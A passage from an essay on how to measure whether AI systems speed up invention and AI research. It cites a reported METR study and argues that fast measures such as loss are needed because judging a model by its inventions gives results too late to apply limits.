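Even a perfect score for one machine would not settle the feedback test, which requires comparing successive machines. If they multiplied the pace of invention by 4, then 5, then 5.5, progress would be levelling off, whereas if they multiplied it by 4, then 8, then 20, each machine would be adding more than the last. The next question would be how much of that increase came from the machines' own inventions.

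The closest thing to such a measure today is the last item on Kaplan's list, how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR published a heavily redacted study in November 2026 which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The study estimates the right quantity, but it covers only one field at one company, and outsiders can't see much of the evidence.

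The main disadvantage of judging an AI by its inventions is that the results come late. A company can calculate a model's loss as soon as pretraining ends, while a new battery may need years of testing before anybody knows whether it was a good invention. A limit has to apply before the machine does the work that the limit is meant to prevent. Companies may therefore need a quick measure such as loss, even though it is a poor guide to invention, and they could use slower measures to find out how far to trust it.
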